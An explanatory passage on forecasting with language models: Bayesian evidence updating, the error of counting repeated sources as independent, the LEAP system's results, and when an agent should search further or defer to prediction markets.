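A system can also have a language model assess each piece of evidence and then use a formula to calculate the final forecast. Suppose a town plans to open a new bridge by June, and 20% of similar bridges have opened on time, so the starting odds are 1:4. The contractor says work is on schedule, which is twice as common before an on-time opening as before a late one, so the odds become 2:4, or a 33% chance. A recent photograph shows the road deck in place, which is three times as common before an on-time opening as before a late one, so the odds become 6:4, or a 60% chance.

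If a second newspaper reprints the contractor's statement, the forecast should stay at 60%. A formula that counts the reprint as new evidence doubles the odds again, to 12:4, and gives 75%. If the contractor's statement were the only evidence, the same mistake would raise the forecast from 33% to 50%.

Counting copies of an estimate as independent also makes ranges too narrow. Suppose a forecaster uses similar bridges to estimate a cost of €10 million, with a standard deviation of €4 million. Adding one independent estimate with the same standard deviation reduces the combined standard deviation to €2.8 million. If the formula counts four copies of that estimate as independent, it falls to €1.8 million, even though the extra copies add no information.

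In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that starts from a prior and adjusts it for the evidence. The prior comes from historical figures where they exist, and otherwise usually from a language model that has not seen the evidence. A language model then reads the evidence one item at a time and describes how strongly each item supports each outcome. The system converts these descriptions into numbers, keeps one item from each group that appears to share a source, and combines the rest with the prior. With little evidence, the forecast stays close to the prior, so its range is wide if similar cases vary a lot.

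The table compares LEAP with an ordinary prompt that gives the model all the evidence at once.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Ordinary prompt with LEAP's prior, average of two answers | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

Without the prior, LEAP did worse than the ordinary prompt. Grouping items by source accounted for much of the improvement in calibration. Full LEAP used about twice as much text as one ordinary prompt, but it also beat the average of two ordinary answers, which together used about as much text as LEAP. In the main comparison of five models, LEAP improved the Brier score for three and made it slightly worse for two.

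Chen and colleagues expect LEAP to give wider ranges when evidence is sparse, but their main results do not sort questions by the amount of evidence available. They report that LEAP was less overconfident than the ordinary prompt, by 13 percentage points for forecasts 7 days ahead and by 23 points at 60 days. Longer-range forecasts often have less evidence, but they also leave more time for unpredictable events, so this result mixes reducible and irreducible uncertainty. The benchmark also includes questions about existing facts.

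LEAP's weak point on a question with little data is its prior. If no historical figures exist, a language model supplies the base rate from memory, and there is little evidence to correct a bad guess. When the prior does come from historical figures, LEAP discards any item of evidence that implies a value more than four standard deviations from the historical average. This catches mistakes such as confused units, but it would also remove the first accurate report of a price that extreme.

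### Forecasting, searching or deferring to a market

An agent has to decide whether another search is worthwhile. For a calibrated forecaster, the expected improvement in the Brier score equals the expected squared change in the forecast. If a call to the town hall would settle the unreported council election, it would move the forecast from 50% to 0% or 100%, so the expected improvement is 0.25. If nobody is likely to answer, so that the call has only a one-in-ten chance of settling the question, the expected improvement is 0.025. If research on a share price would move a 50% forecast to 49% or 51%, the expected improvement is 0.0001.

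This rule separates uncertainty that more information could reduce from uncertainty that it couldn't, but the agent has to predict how far a search would move its forecast. Sarfati and colleagues propose using the spread of a model's early answers to trigger further search, but the spread shows only that the model is unsure, not whether a search would help. Stopping too early means missing information, while a low threshold for searching wastes effort and brings in more material that the model may weigh too heavily.

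An agent can also use the market price as its forecast when a market exists. Lee and colleagues propose training a system to choose between forecasting directly, searching first and deferring to the market, but they have not built or tested one. Their *TimeSeek* results suggest deferring when the market is confident. The table shows cases where Claude Opus 4.5's forecast differed from the market price by more than 20 percentage points.

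| Market price | Cases | Outcome was on Claude's side | Brier skill score against the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of 50% | 68 | 81% | 0.476 |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 20% | −0.720 |

Deferring to the market whenever it was confident would have improved Claude's score, but it might also have discarded useful information. The outcome was on Claude's side 20% of the time, and it should have been less than 10% if the market's prices were accurate. A forecast between Claude's and the market's might have done better than either. But the same market can appear at up to five dates, and Lee and colleagues derived the pattern from the same data, so the rule needs a test on new markets.

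All the markets in *TimeSeek* had at least $5,000 of trading, but a question about a town's bridge would probably have no market, so the agent would have to rely on the record of similar cases. It could report that 4 of 20 similar bridges opened on time, forecast 20%, and name the town's engineer as someone who might know more. This doesn't reduce the share of questions the agent answers, but it gives a cautious answer even when a better search would have found the construction schedule.

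Developers could still train and test a system on such questions without a market, because its forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known. They could collect old local records, or take well-covered events and withhold most of the articles, as Damani and colleagues did with paragraphs. Withholding articles is easier, but a model may remember a famous subject from its training data, so a test of genuinely data-poor questions would also need some obscure events.
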